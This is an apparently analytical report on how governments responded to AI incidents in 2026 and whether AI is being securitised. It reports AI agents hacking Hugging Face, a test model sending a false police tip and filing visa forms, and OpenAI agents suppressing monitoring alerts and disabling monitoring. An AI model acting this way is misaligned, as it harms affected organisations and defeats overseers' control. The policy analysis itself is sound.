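| Breaches disclosed by Anthropic, Meta and Google | At the latest, when the companies disclosed them between July and September | US consumer protection investigation, confirmed on 30 September | US demand for documents from Anthropic, 14 October; no order or penalty known |
| Visa forms submitted by an Anthropic model, May and August | 8 October | White House statement on incident reporting, 9 October | None; the statement named no penalty |
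| Sexual deepfakes made with Grok | January at the latest | European Commission investigation, January | EU ban, from 2 December |

A demand for documents is binding because a company must answer it or challenge it, but it does not make anyone safer by itself.

### When officials found out

Officials learned of the Hugging Face attack quickly because the victim noticed it. Hugging Face announced the intrusion three days after it ended, before it knew whose agents were responsible. It found out the following week, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026). Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that OpenAI had been in contact with the US government since it learned of the breach. Combs (2026) reported on 23 July, in *Did OpenAI underplay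 or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, that the FBI had declined to comment.

The Australian government waited much longer to learn of an incident. On 18 June, an AI system gained access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and the government heard about it on 10 September. Anthropic's first three disclosed breaches dated back to April, but the company announced them only on 30 July.

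Such delays can have two causes, which need different remedies. The developer may not know what its system has done, or it may know and not tell anyone. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case in which we know how long each delay lasted. In July, a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, so it was unaware of the problem for about two months and then took perhaps a week or two to report it.

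A reporting deadline shortens only the second period. New York's 72-hour rule, had it applied, would have brought news of the false tip forward by a couple of weeks at most. To shorten the first period, developers have to monitor their agents better, and that may be getting harder. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

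The incidents in the table are also a small sample. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 known incidents at OpenAI. If officials learned of most of the others late or not at all, the public cases make the governance lag look shorter than it was.

### The companies slowed down first

On 18 August, 28 days after admitting its role in the attack, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Three days later Anthropic said it had stopped outside cybersecurity tests and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. After another OpenAI agent got around a restriction on 20 September, the company announced a broader pause covering its most capable models and put off the launch of its newest model.

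AI company employees called for an industry-wide slowdown in a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating globally, to give safety measures time to catch up. Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) reports his warning that, without a slowdown, AI could within six to 12 months be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet. Anthropic committed to the independent evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

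A company can pause its own training quickly because it has the facts first and needs no hearing, vote or court order. But it also decides what the pause covers and when it ends, and its competitors can carry on. OpenAI held back a model in September, but before the end of the year Epoch AI's staff were trying out a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, so no government was going to make these pauses an industry-wide rule.

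### Inquiries, subpoenas and a lawsuit

By 11 September, Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. A legislative inquiry can obtain documents and bring executives to a public hearing, much as the Australian hearing did in the Medicare case, but legislators must pass a law before they can penalise anyone for what they find.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Two weeks later it sent OpenAI and Anthropic legally binding demands for documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

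It is unclear how far the attack prompted this investigation. CBS News says the FTC began it in the summer, while Axios reported that it was under way before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. If Axios is right, the attack did not prompt the investigation, though it may have given the FTC more to ask about. It is also unclear how far the attack prompted the requests for information that the EU's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic in late August. They were part of the Office's first round under new powers, so it might well have sent them anyway.

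California went to court first. Its attorney general began investigating after the attack and came to regard it as "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). He sued on 16 November, 118 days after OpenAI's announcement. The suit alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Both legal grounds are much older than SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, so California did not have to wait for new legislation.

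California wants $2,500 for each violation, along with better monitoring and secure test environments (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The penalty could be much larger if the court counted misled customers instead. The state has also asked the judge to take away any profits from the practices it objects to and to order the company to change them. That order would matter most, since it could require a leading developer to meet a particular standard of isolation and monitoring.

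OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found, and that the company has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The complaint about being singled out is reasonable and supports a rule for all laboratories, but the reply does not address the charge that OpenAI missed warning signs before the attack. The court will have to decide whether it did, perhaps years from now. Until then, the suit puts pressure on OpenAI without requiring it to do anything new.

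### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord on "super intelligence", the White House's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding".

According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the companies promised in the accord to set up internal controls that track what their models can do, teams to run those controls, and an independent committee to oversee the teams. They also promised to work with independent auditors. An auditor who can see a company's logs might catch a badly isolated test before it causes harm. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, and the accord gives no public body the power to check the auditor's work. The accord may therefore improve companies'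 own rules without adding to the capacity to govern AI.

At first, the promises had no public timetable. On 3 December administration officials met the signatories and set some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them. By 31 December the companies are to have an internal team and an outside auditor, and to announce how their controls will stop models from getting into systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls in place, and "will aim" to have had a board committee review compliance. The first deadline falls more than five months after the attack on Hugging Face. That is faster than most legislation, but nobody has said what happens to a company that misses the deadline.

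Washington was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, and it is easier to make companies do something they already say they are doing.

### Is incident reporting compulsory?

The American government responded to one incident the day after Anthropic reported it. On 4 October, Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate AI policy. On 8 October, Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a real government website. The department processed none of them. The next day, the task force said that AI companies must disclose incidents and repair the damage. It called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting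 after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the task force named no penalty or means of enforcement.

On 16 October three federal agencies, including the standards institute NIST, published explicitly voluntary practices for handling incidents. On 17 October Clayton said the task force was still considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). In practice, the obligation was a strong request. Companies that depend on federal contracts or goodwill may well comply, but those with something to hide have less reason to.

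The voluntary practices are still useful. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions nobody told it to take and thereby undermines the limits set by its operator, even if nobody outside the company is affected. They also cover near misses, which happen more often than accidents and can reveal a weakness before it does harm. Hoefer lists what companies should do afterwards, including preserving evidence, keeping logs that are hard to tamper with, and finding the cause before they restart the system. If enough companies follow the practices, officials will at least be able to compare reports.

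Companies have a reason to leave things out, though, because a frank report gives prosecutors and plaintiffs evidence of what the engineers knew and when. In November the task force urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Similarly, in American aviation, pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake can usually avoid a penalty. But federal agencies cannot promise leniency on behalf of California or a private plaintiff, and too much leniency would give companies less reason to prevent incidents.

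The task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of building the reporting system. It did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, on 15 October, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force's recommendations are due in the first half of February 2027, about seven months after the attack on Hugging Face.

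The Justice Department announced a task force on 5 November. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force is meant to coordinate investigations and recommend priorities, and its founding memorandum stresses misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. A developer that carelessly lets its own agents escape does not easily fit that description, although the memorandum also mentions other unlawful conduct by companies.

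Congress could make reporting compulsory, but a president who dislikes binding rules can veto its bills. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* counts 56 Democratic senators and at least 250 Democratic representatives after November's elections. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. 80,000 Hours sees signs that mandatory incident reporting might attract that many. In one poll, four in five Americans wanted the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, and support was nearly as high among Republicans as among Democrats.

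### Why the deepfake ban came sooner

The EU's ban on AI-made intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material has applied since 2 December, about eleven months after the European Commission began investigating the Grok images.

Officials could learn of the problem without the developer's help, because the images were public and the people in them could complain. The Commission could investigate at once under the Digital Services Act. Legislators were already considering the Omnibus amendments to the AI Act, so they could add a ban without starting a new legislative process.

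The ban was easy to agree on because few politicians want to defend tools that create fake nude images of people without their consent, and companies can obey it without losing much revenue. A rule against AI agents escaping from tests would be harder to write, because legislators would have to specify how well a company must isolate a test, what it must monitor and who checks. They would also be regulating work that governments consider economically and militarily valuable.

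The response looks slower when measured from the first sexual deepfakes. People have been making them since at least 2017, so the ban came about nine years later, and only after one widely used tool had made the problem much worse. The governance lag also continued past 2 December, because its last stage ends when someone who breaks the rule faces a consequence.

### Do crises produce governance?

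Wilkinson and colleagues argue that rapid progress on global AI governance may become possible only after a crisis makes inaction too damaging. They call such crises "focusing events". These rare, highly visible events temporarily weaken the people who could otherwise block a decision. The opportunity to act passes when attention moves on or those people regain control. Whether anyone uses it depends on how people frame the event, who has legitimate authority, whether channels for coordination already exist, and whether the main players have compatible goals.

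The incidents changed American policy. An administration that opposed AI rules set up a task force, told companies to report incidents and got them to sign an accord. The United States and China also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. But the incidents led to no new federal law, no right for officials to inspect a model before release, and no international limit on what a developer may build.

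The events of 2026 better fit another part of Chatham House's argument, that crises mostly activate existing mechanisms and seldom create new ones. Its example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, a global agreement to phase down certain greenhouse gases. Governments reached it faster because a draft had been ready for years before they were willing to sign. The firmest responses in 2026 also used existing mechanisms: California's old laws, the FTC's powers, and the Omnibus. Where officials had to build something new, such as a national reporting system, they were still designing it in the autumn.

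How people framed the attack also mattered, and they disagreed about it from the start. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told The Korea Times that talk of an agent acting alone shifts some of the blame away from OpenAI, since people had decided to switch off its safeguards. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, considered it the most autonomous cyber operation yet by a language model. Both can be right, but their views point to different remedies. Existing liability law can handle a company's negligence, but the case for international rules is much stronger if the attack was an early sign that developers cannot control their systems. Bonta and Clayton both described it as negligence, which made it easier to hold OpenAI responsible and gave other countries less reason to negotiate.

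These few cases cannot settle whether the argument is right, partly because the attack on Hugging Face was probably too small to count as a crisis in Wilkinson and colleagues' sense. Their examples include frozen financial markets and the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. States adopted two binding conventions, on early notification of nuclear accidents and on assistance, five months after Chernobyl, whereas the White House was setting dates for voluntary commitments nearly five months after the attack on Hugging Face. But Chernobyl killed people and spread radiation across borders, and the drafters could build on guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency had already issued.

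Some of the autumn's activity would probably have happened without the incidents, though this can't be tested. California and the EU had already written reporting duties into law, the FTC may have started its investigation before the attack became public, and an election was approaching and voters were worried about AI.

Lists of famous crises exaggerate how often crises lead to new rules or institutions, because people remember the disasters that did and tend to forget the ones that led to nothing. To correct for this, a researcher would have to start from all technological accidents above a certain size and count how many led to binding rules within, say, two years. With that time limit, rules adopted as late as 2028 would still count as a response to the AI incidents of 2026.

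## What is securitisation, and is the securitisation of AI accelerating?

When AI agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, Donald Trump chose the director of national intelligence, rather than a product regulator, to coordinate the American response. Choices like this lead people to say that governments are securitising AI, meaning treating it as a threat to survival, at an accelerating pace. There is fairly good evidence that American security agencies have a larger role in AI policy than in 2022, but it is much harder to show that the shift is speeding up.

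### How an issue becomes a security issue

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Securitisation starts when an actor with some authority, such as a minister or a general, says that something the listeners value, usually their state, faces a threat to its survival. Scholars call the valued thing the "referent object". The actor then says that normal politics is too slow and asks for exceptional measures, such as secrecy, emergency powers or spending without the usual scrutiny.

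So far the actor has only made a securitising move. The issue becomes securitised when the relevant audience accepts the argument. That audience might be a parliament, the voters or a small committee with a budget. Buzan and his co-authors require only that the audience would now tolerate an emergency measure, even if the government does not take one.

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for limits on computing power, enforced if necessary by air strikes on data centres. His argument had an actor, an object to protect (humanity), a threat and an exceptional measure, but it lacked an audience that accepted it, since no government took it up. The American limits on chip sales to China were much more successful. Officials argued that the chips would strengthen China's armed forces, politicians of both parties largely agreed, and the government restricted a trade that had been legal. But few of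 these officials and politicians claimed that America's survival was at stake, so even this case fits the theory only loosely.

Whether an issue is securitised is a separate matter from whether the danger is real. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the Bush administration persuaded Congress that Iraqi weapons of mass destruction were a grave threat, and inspectors later found no stockpiles. Road accidents kill more than a million people a year worldwide, but governments deal with them through ordinary rules such as speed limits and seat belt laws.

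Didier Bigo and others in the Paris School think this account relies too heavily on speeches. They study the routine work of police, border guards and intelligence analysts. An issue can gradually become a security matter because an agency adds a category to a database, or because only its staff have clearance to read a file, without anyone declaring an emergency or persuading an audience. A researcher following Bigo would therefore read budgets, staff lists and rules on who may see what, rather than the speeches and votes that Buzan and his co-authors emphasise. The two kinds of evidence can support opposite conclusions about the same government, as they do in the United States.

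In 2009 Buzan and Wæver added the idea of macrosecuritisation, in which the group said to be under threat is humanity or another group larger than a state. Smaller threats can then be treated as part of the larger one. During the Cold War, for example, Western governments could treat a strike or a coup in a distant country as part of the struggle with communism. Buzan and Wæver thought that states last better than humanity as the thing to be protected, because rivalry with other states gives a state's people a shared identity. A warning that AI threatens everyone's survival can therefore turn into a claim about beating another country.

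### Twenty-five American texts

*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) examines 25 American texts for these patterns, drawn from government bodies, from technical and scientific organisations and experts, and from CNN and The New York Times. Its scheme separates two kinds of security language from ordinary politics.

| Way of talking | What the speaker claims | What it justifies |
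|---|---|---|
| Threat | A danger will directly harm something we value | Exceptional measures, including secrecy |
| Risk | Certain conditions could lead to harm | Precautions and safety margins |
| Ordinary politics | The issue is manageable | Trade-offs against other goods |

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells labelled passages with 30 codes and counted how often they used each one. They used "security" 1,367 times and "risk" 1,135 times, compared with 383 for "threat" and 255 for "adversary". They used "militarisation" 575 times and "regulation" 457 times.

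The pairings of codes are more informative than the totals. "Regulation" appeared together with "risk" 66 times, with "threat" seven times and with "adversary" once. "Militarisation" appeared with "adversary" 18 times, even though "adversary" was the rarest of the codes just listed. Texts that described AI as a risk tended to discuss rules, while texts that named an enemy tended to discuss armed force.

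Two official documents illustrate the contrast. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body, militarisation made up 10.67 per cent of the codings and regulation 3.34 per cent. The report mentioned China 696 times. In Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, militarisation made up 1.60 per cent and regulation 20.32 per cent. Two of the 25 texts, including a 2024 State Department statement, contained no security language of either kind.

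The scientists mostly spoke for humanity as a whole. In statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of researchers from several countries, they warned of catastrophe but asked for regulation and international cooperation, so Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class these statements as risk-based macrosecuritisation. They class the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement from 2023 as threat-based, because it mentions extinction and lists AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay "Situational Awareness" instead cast the United States as defender of the free world against China.

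The study is good evidence that American writers securitise AI in more than one way, but weak evidence of how much they do so. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells searched government websites for documents that dealt with AI in connection with national security, technological risks or emerging threats, so their sample was bound to contain a lot of security language. Long documents also add more to the totals than short ones. The codes describe what speakers said, but in the theory, securitisation depends on whether an audience accepted it.

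It is also debatable whether risk language should count as securitisation. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells count Biden's order because it presents AI as an unusual danger and refers to national security. But they also write that its main requirement, that developers of large models report on their training and tests, belongs to normal politics, since drug makers and airlines face similar requirements. If the definition is broad enough, nearly every AI safety rule counts as evidence that governments are securitising AI.

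The study can't show change over time either. The share of militarisation codings fell from 10.67 per cent in the 2019 report to 1.60 per cent in the 2023 order, more likely because a security commission wrote the first and the White House wrote the second than because securitisation was in retreat. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call the evidence inconclusive on whether threat language was associated with Trump's first term and risk language with Biden's.

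### The same word in three jurisdictions

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compare policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China. They treat each set of texts as a network in which words are linked if they tend to occur within 15 words of each other. The strength of a link is the normalised pointwise mutual information,

NPMI(x, y) = ln[p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y))] / −ln p(x,y),

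where p(x) is the share of 15-word windows that contain word x and p(x,y) the share that contain both words. A value of 0 means that the words meet as often as chance would predict, and 1 means that they occur only together. If "safety" and "health" each appeared in 10 per cent of windows and both appeared in 4 per cent, the value would be about 0.43.

| | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
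| Word with the most links | High risk | Risk | *Anquan* (safety or security) |
| Word with the best-connected neighbours | Conformity assessment | Education | Generated content |
| Word most closely tied to "safety" | Health (0.517) | Robustness (0.383) | Stability (0.242) |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same words to mean different things. The EU treats AI as a product that needs a certificate, the United States as a system whose performance engineers can improve, and China as part of the infrastructure of a stable society. If so, officials who sign the same declaration on "AI safety" may have agreed on less than they think.

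Some of the contrasts probably come from the kind of text rather than a deep difference in outlook. The AI Act is a product law, so certification terms are bound to be central to it. The numbers are also less precise than they look. The published link counts are consistent with networks of about 50 words each, where "risk" is linked to 19 other words in the American texts and "high risk" to 18 in the European ones. Chinese also has one word for both safety and security, so the word alone doesn't show whether an official means a faulty product or a foreign enemy.

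Guo and Zhang begin from the premise that the major powers have securitised AI, but their results for the EU don't fit it well. Conformity assessments, technical documentation and quality management are routine administration, far from emergency politics. Even in the American network, the most influential words were education, employment and finance, not defence. The analysis pools texts from 2023 to 2025, so it can't show whether security language became more common in those years.

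Daniel Mügge, a political scientist at the University of Amsterdam, comes closer to describing a change. In "The securitization of the EU's digital tech regulation" (2023), he argued that security and geopolitical concerns had entered a field that the EU had treated mainly as a matter of markets and rights. But the paper covers only one jurisdiction, predates most of the events at issue here, and describes the direction of change without giving a rate to compare with later ones. The AI Act is mixed evidence for his argument because it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This keeps the law civilian but leaves the most sensitive uses of AI to national security services.

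### What would count as acceleration

Measurements from two dates can show that securitisation is growing, but showing that it is accelerating takes at least three, all made with the same method. Suppose that security measures made up 10 per cent of a government's AI policy in one year and 15 per cent in the next. A figure of 20 per cent in the third year would mean that securitisation was growing at a steady pace, while 25 per cent would mean that it was accelerating.

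The share of security measures matters because governments are making more AI policy of every kind. If 10 of a government's 50 AI measures were security measures in one year and 20 of 200 were in the next, the number would have doubled while the share fell by half. A fair count also has to subtract the measures that a government weakens or repeals.

No published series meets these conditions, so the best available substitute is to judge whether each government decision moved towards securitisation or away from it. The list below covers the best-known cases in the United States and Britain.

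| Date | Decision | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China | Towards security |
| October 2023 | United States tightens the restrictions | Towards |
| December 2024 | United States adds memory chips and 140 companies | Towards |
| January 2025 | United States announces a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips | Towards |
| February 2025 | Britain renames its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute | Towards |
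| May 2025 | United States drops the worldwide scheme | Away |
| June 2025 | United States renames its AI Safety Institute | Mixed |
| August 2025 | United States agrees to sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China for a share of the revenue | Away |
| December 2025 | Trump agrees to sales of the stronger H200 chip | Away |
| June 2026 | Executive order on tests of AI models' cyber abilities | Mixed |
| October 2026 | Trump creates the Super Intelligence Force | Mixed |
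| November 2026 | United States tightens limits on China's access to chips | Towards |

The number of steps towards security minus the number of steps away from it is 1 for each year from 2022 to 2024, −1 for 2025 and 1 for 2026. If the three mixed decisions count as steps towards security, the figures for 2025 and 2026 become 0 and 3, and 2026 looks like an acceleration. Whether securitisation is accelerating therefore depends on how one reads three of the twelve decisions, and someone else's list would include different ones. The count also gives a chip ban that affects billions of dollars in trade the same weight as a change of name.

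### New names and chips for sale

The British government announced the institute's new name at the time of the Munich Security Conference. It set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. These decisions did narrow the institute's scope towards security. But its chair, Ian Hogarth, said security had been its focus from the start, which suggests the name changed more than the work did.

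The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a name with neither "safety" nor "security" in it. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that people had used national security as a cover for regulation, but he told the centre to concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons and to assess the AI of foreign adversaries. The two allies' institutes had come to have more similar tasks, although their names implied that the countries were moving in different directions.

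Export controls are the strongest case of exceptional treatment and the clearest sign that it can be reversed. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a worldwide licensing scheme that would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. The Trump administration dropped it two days before companies had to comply. In April 2025 it blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the earlier limits. By August it had agreed to let Nvidia sell the chip there in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December Trump agreed to sales of the H200 for a 25 per cent share.

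A government that believed these chips threatened the nation's survival would be unlikely to sell permission to export them. Nvidia argued that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, which is also a kind of security argument, but the revenue shares make the commercial motive obvious. The new restrictions of November 2026 show that security concerns still influenced policy after the bargaining. The government has both loosened and tightened the controls since 2025, so the apparent trend depends on which decisions are compared.

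Defence spending on AI has probably grown, though the published figures cannot show how fast. The Pentagon requested about $1.8 billion for AI in its 2025 budget and $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems in its 2026 budget. These categories overlap but are not the same, since most of the cost of an autonomous boat is the boat itself rather than its AI. In July 2025 the Pentagon also awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. American intelligence agencies publish only their total budgets, so outsiders cannot work out what they spend on AI. Armies buy most useful technologies sooner or later, so a larger military budget for AI shows demand for the tool and does not necessarily mean that governments are treating the technology itself as a danger.

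### Who tests the strongest models

Security agencies have gained more from the rise in AI's cyber abilities than from any change of name. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and in September OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the full cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra. The companies made these decisions themselves, so the decisions are poor evidence of what states are doing.

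Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the state a part in such decisions. It told several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and they can choose those partners with officials.

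A follower of the Paris School would call this a pure case of securitisation, because an intelligence agency classifies commercial products by a secret standard and officials help decide which companies get them first. NIST, the civilian standards institute, has only a consulting role, through the commerce secretary.

The order is much less remarkable in the terms of Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde. It mentions "new national security considerations" but no threat to survival. The framework for early access is voluntary, and the order states that this section does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for new models. It tells prosecutors to enforce existing laws against crimes committed with AI. The only exceptional feature is secrecy, and the reason for it is ordinary, since a public test of hacking skills would give criminals ideas and let developers train their models for the test.

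### What the Super Intelligence Force has done

The order Trump signed on 29 September 2026 is almost the opposite of a securitising move. It replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the executive branch's language and referred to "limitless opportunities". Its purpose was to improve AI's image, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. The article cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71 per cent wanted stricter guardrails for AI, and describes public fears about electricity prices and jobs. If American voters are the audience for a securitising move, many of them already think AI is dangerous, but not mainly because it threatens national survival.

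Five days later, Trump put the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, who had become director of national intelligence in August. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, this gives American AI policy a strong national security focus. Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", so the danger he named was losing to a rival rather than losing control of AI. In his announcement, Trump likewise gave the force the job of keeping America in the lead.

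The rest of the leadership is less military than the name suggests. Clayton spent most of his career as a corporate lawyer and chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, he has cited the commission and the Federal Reserve as models for managing AI risk. One of his three vice chairs runs the Federal Trade Commission, another runs the government's personnel office, and the third, Emil Michael, comes from the defence department. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, is also a member.

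At its first meeting, on 15 October, the force adopted its charter and commissioned a report from the president's science advisers. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the report's subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The force also planned a committee to coordinate law enforcement and consumer protection, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Stan reported its leaders' warning to AI companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", stern language that a bank regulator might also use.

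The Justice Department's parallel task force is more focused on security. It targets misuse by foreign states and criminals, and its members include the FBI and the National Security Division. It also absorbed the staff and open cases of the department's earlier AI task force, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The earlier task force grew out of the administration's campaign against state AI laws. The new task force will also advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to the memorandum quoted by Bracewell. Because it combines security work with efforts to limit domestic regulation, counting the whole task force as securitisation would be misleading.

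In early December the force offered reassurance when it could easily have raised the alarm. AI companies had made discoveries that bore on cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages. When officials met the companies that had signed the White House accord, both sides repeated the government's view that these discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to CNA. Officials who wanted emergency powers would have had good reason to say something more alarming.

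By then the force had taken no exceptional powers. Its charter reportedly includes the question of whether companies should be legally required to report breaches, but such a requirement would be ordinary regulation even if an intelligence chief proposed it. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, criticised the force for lacking authorisation from Congress. Without that authorisation, a later president could also dissolve it as easily as Trump created it.

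### Emergency powers inside ordinary law

Civilian regulation has also been growing, so security's share of AI policy may not have risen. The EU's duties for frontier models came into force through a product law. In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed dozens of bills on AI and related matters, including protections for children, workers and people who live near data centres.

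Two months later Newsom published recommendations that are harder to classify. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that state officials could order the emergency shutdown of an AI system they consider dangerous if its developer refused to contain it. The other recommendations are much more routine. The state would license auditors and perhaps assign them to companies, cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, and protect whistleblowers who are contractors or former employees. It could also limit the use of AI to design AI.

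Whether a "kill switch" is an exceptional measure depends on whether a law defines the power in advance and lets a court review it. It would be exceptional if a governor could use it in secret or without appeal. Since 2011, the US Food and Drug Administration has been able to order recalls of dangerous food when a company won't act voluntarily, and people don't regard that power as securitisation. In early December, California's legislators had yet to turn the recommendations into a bill, so it was unclear whether the kill switch would have these legal limits.

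### Plausible, but not shown

There is reasonable evidence that securitisation has grown in the United States. In 2021 the NSA had no formal part in deciding which commercial models needed special handling, and no intelligence chief coordinated AI policy. By December 2026 the NSA's director was responsible for designating such models, and the director of national intelligence was coordinating AI policy. Britain's institute also moved closer to the Home Office. The comparison is difficult for China, because its leaders have for years described security as part of almost every area of policy, which leaves less of an ordinary baseline to compare AI against. Most of the evidence comes from one country, so it cannot support a general claim that *states* are securitising AI ever faster.

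Securitisation plausibly accelerated in the United States in 2026. Models with strong cyber abilities gave security agencies a practical reason to get involved, the summer's incidents gave them a public one, and the June order and the October task force came within about four months of each other. But a cluster of decisions after a shock may be a one-off increase rather than the start of a faster trend, and it will take years to know which. The reversals on chips and the voluntary terms of the June order are evidence against a steady rise.

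Researchers could test the claim with modest effort. They could apply Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's codes to every presidential document on AI in each year since 2019, which would keep the type of author constant, and separately count the exceptional measures in force at the end of each year. If both series rose by more each year than the year before, that would show that securitisation is accelerating in the United States. Without such figures, the claim is a reasonable guess based on a year of unusual headlines.

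## Does securitisation widen the gap or help to close it?

American security agencies took on a larger role in AI policy in 2026. The effect on the governance gap depends on both the capacity public bodies have and the capacity AI requires. An NSA engineer who can test a frontier model adds to governance capacity just as a civilian engineer would, since the NSA is a public body. But if treating AI as a matter of national survival makes states build dangerous systems sooner, governing AI also requires more capacity, and the gap can widen even while security agencies are hiring.

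### When regulation looks like surrender

The best-known argument that securitisation widens the gap concerns rivalry between countries. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. People who hold this belief think that each month gained does more for national security than oversight could do by reducing risk. In 2025, for example, supporters of a proposed ten-year ban on American state AI laws warned that the United States would lose to China without the ban.

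That example also shows the limits of the argument, because the Senate rejected the ban almost unanimously. China writes AI rules within months while competing with the United States, so rivalry does not always lead to deregulation. Companies would also lobby against expensive rules if China had no AI industry. Citing national security makes their case more respectable, but it is hard to tell how often this changes the result.

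Abiri argues that the sacrifice makes sense only if the resulting lead will last, if rules slow developers down a great deal, and if a lead gained without safeguards makes the country safer. He rejects all three assumptions. On the first, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. A supporter of the race could answer that a country with a short lead has all the more reason not to waste it. Whether that reply holds depends on how a rule causes delay. If officials review every model for a month before release while the developer works on the next one, each model comes out a month late but the delays do not accumulate. The country loses one month of its lead, which is a twelfth of a one-year lead but half of a two-month lead.

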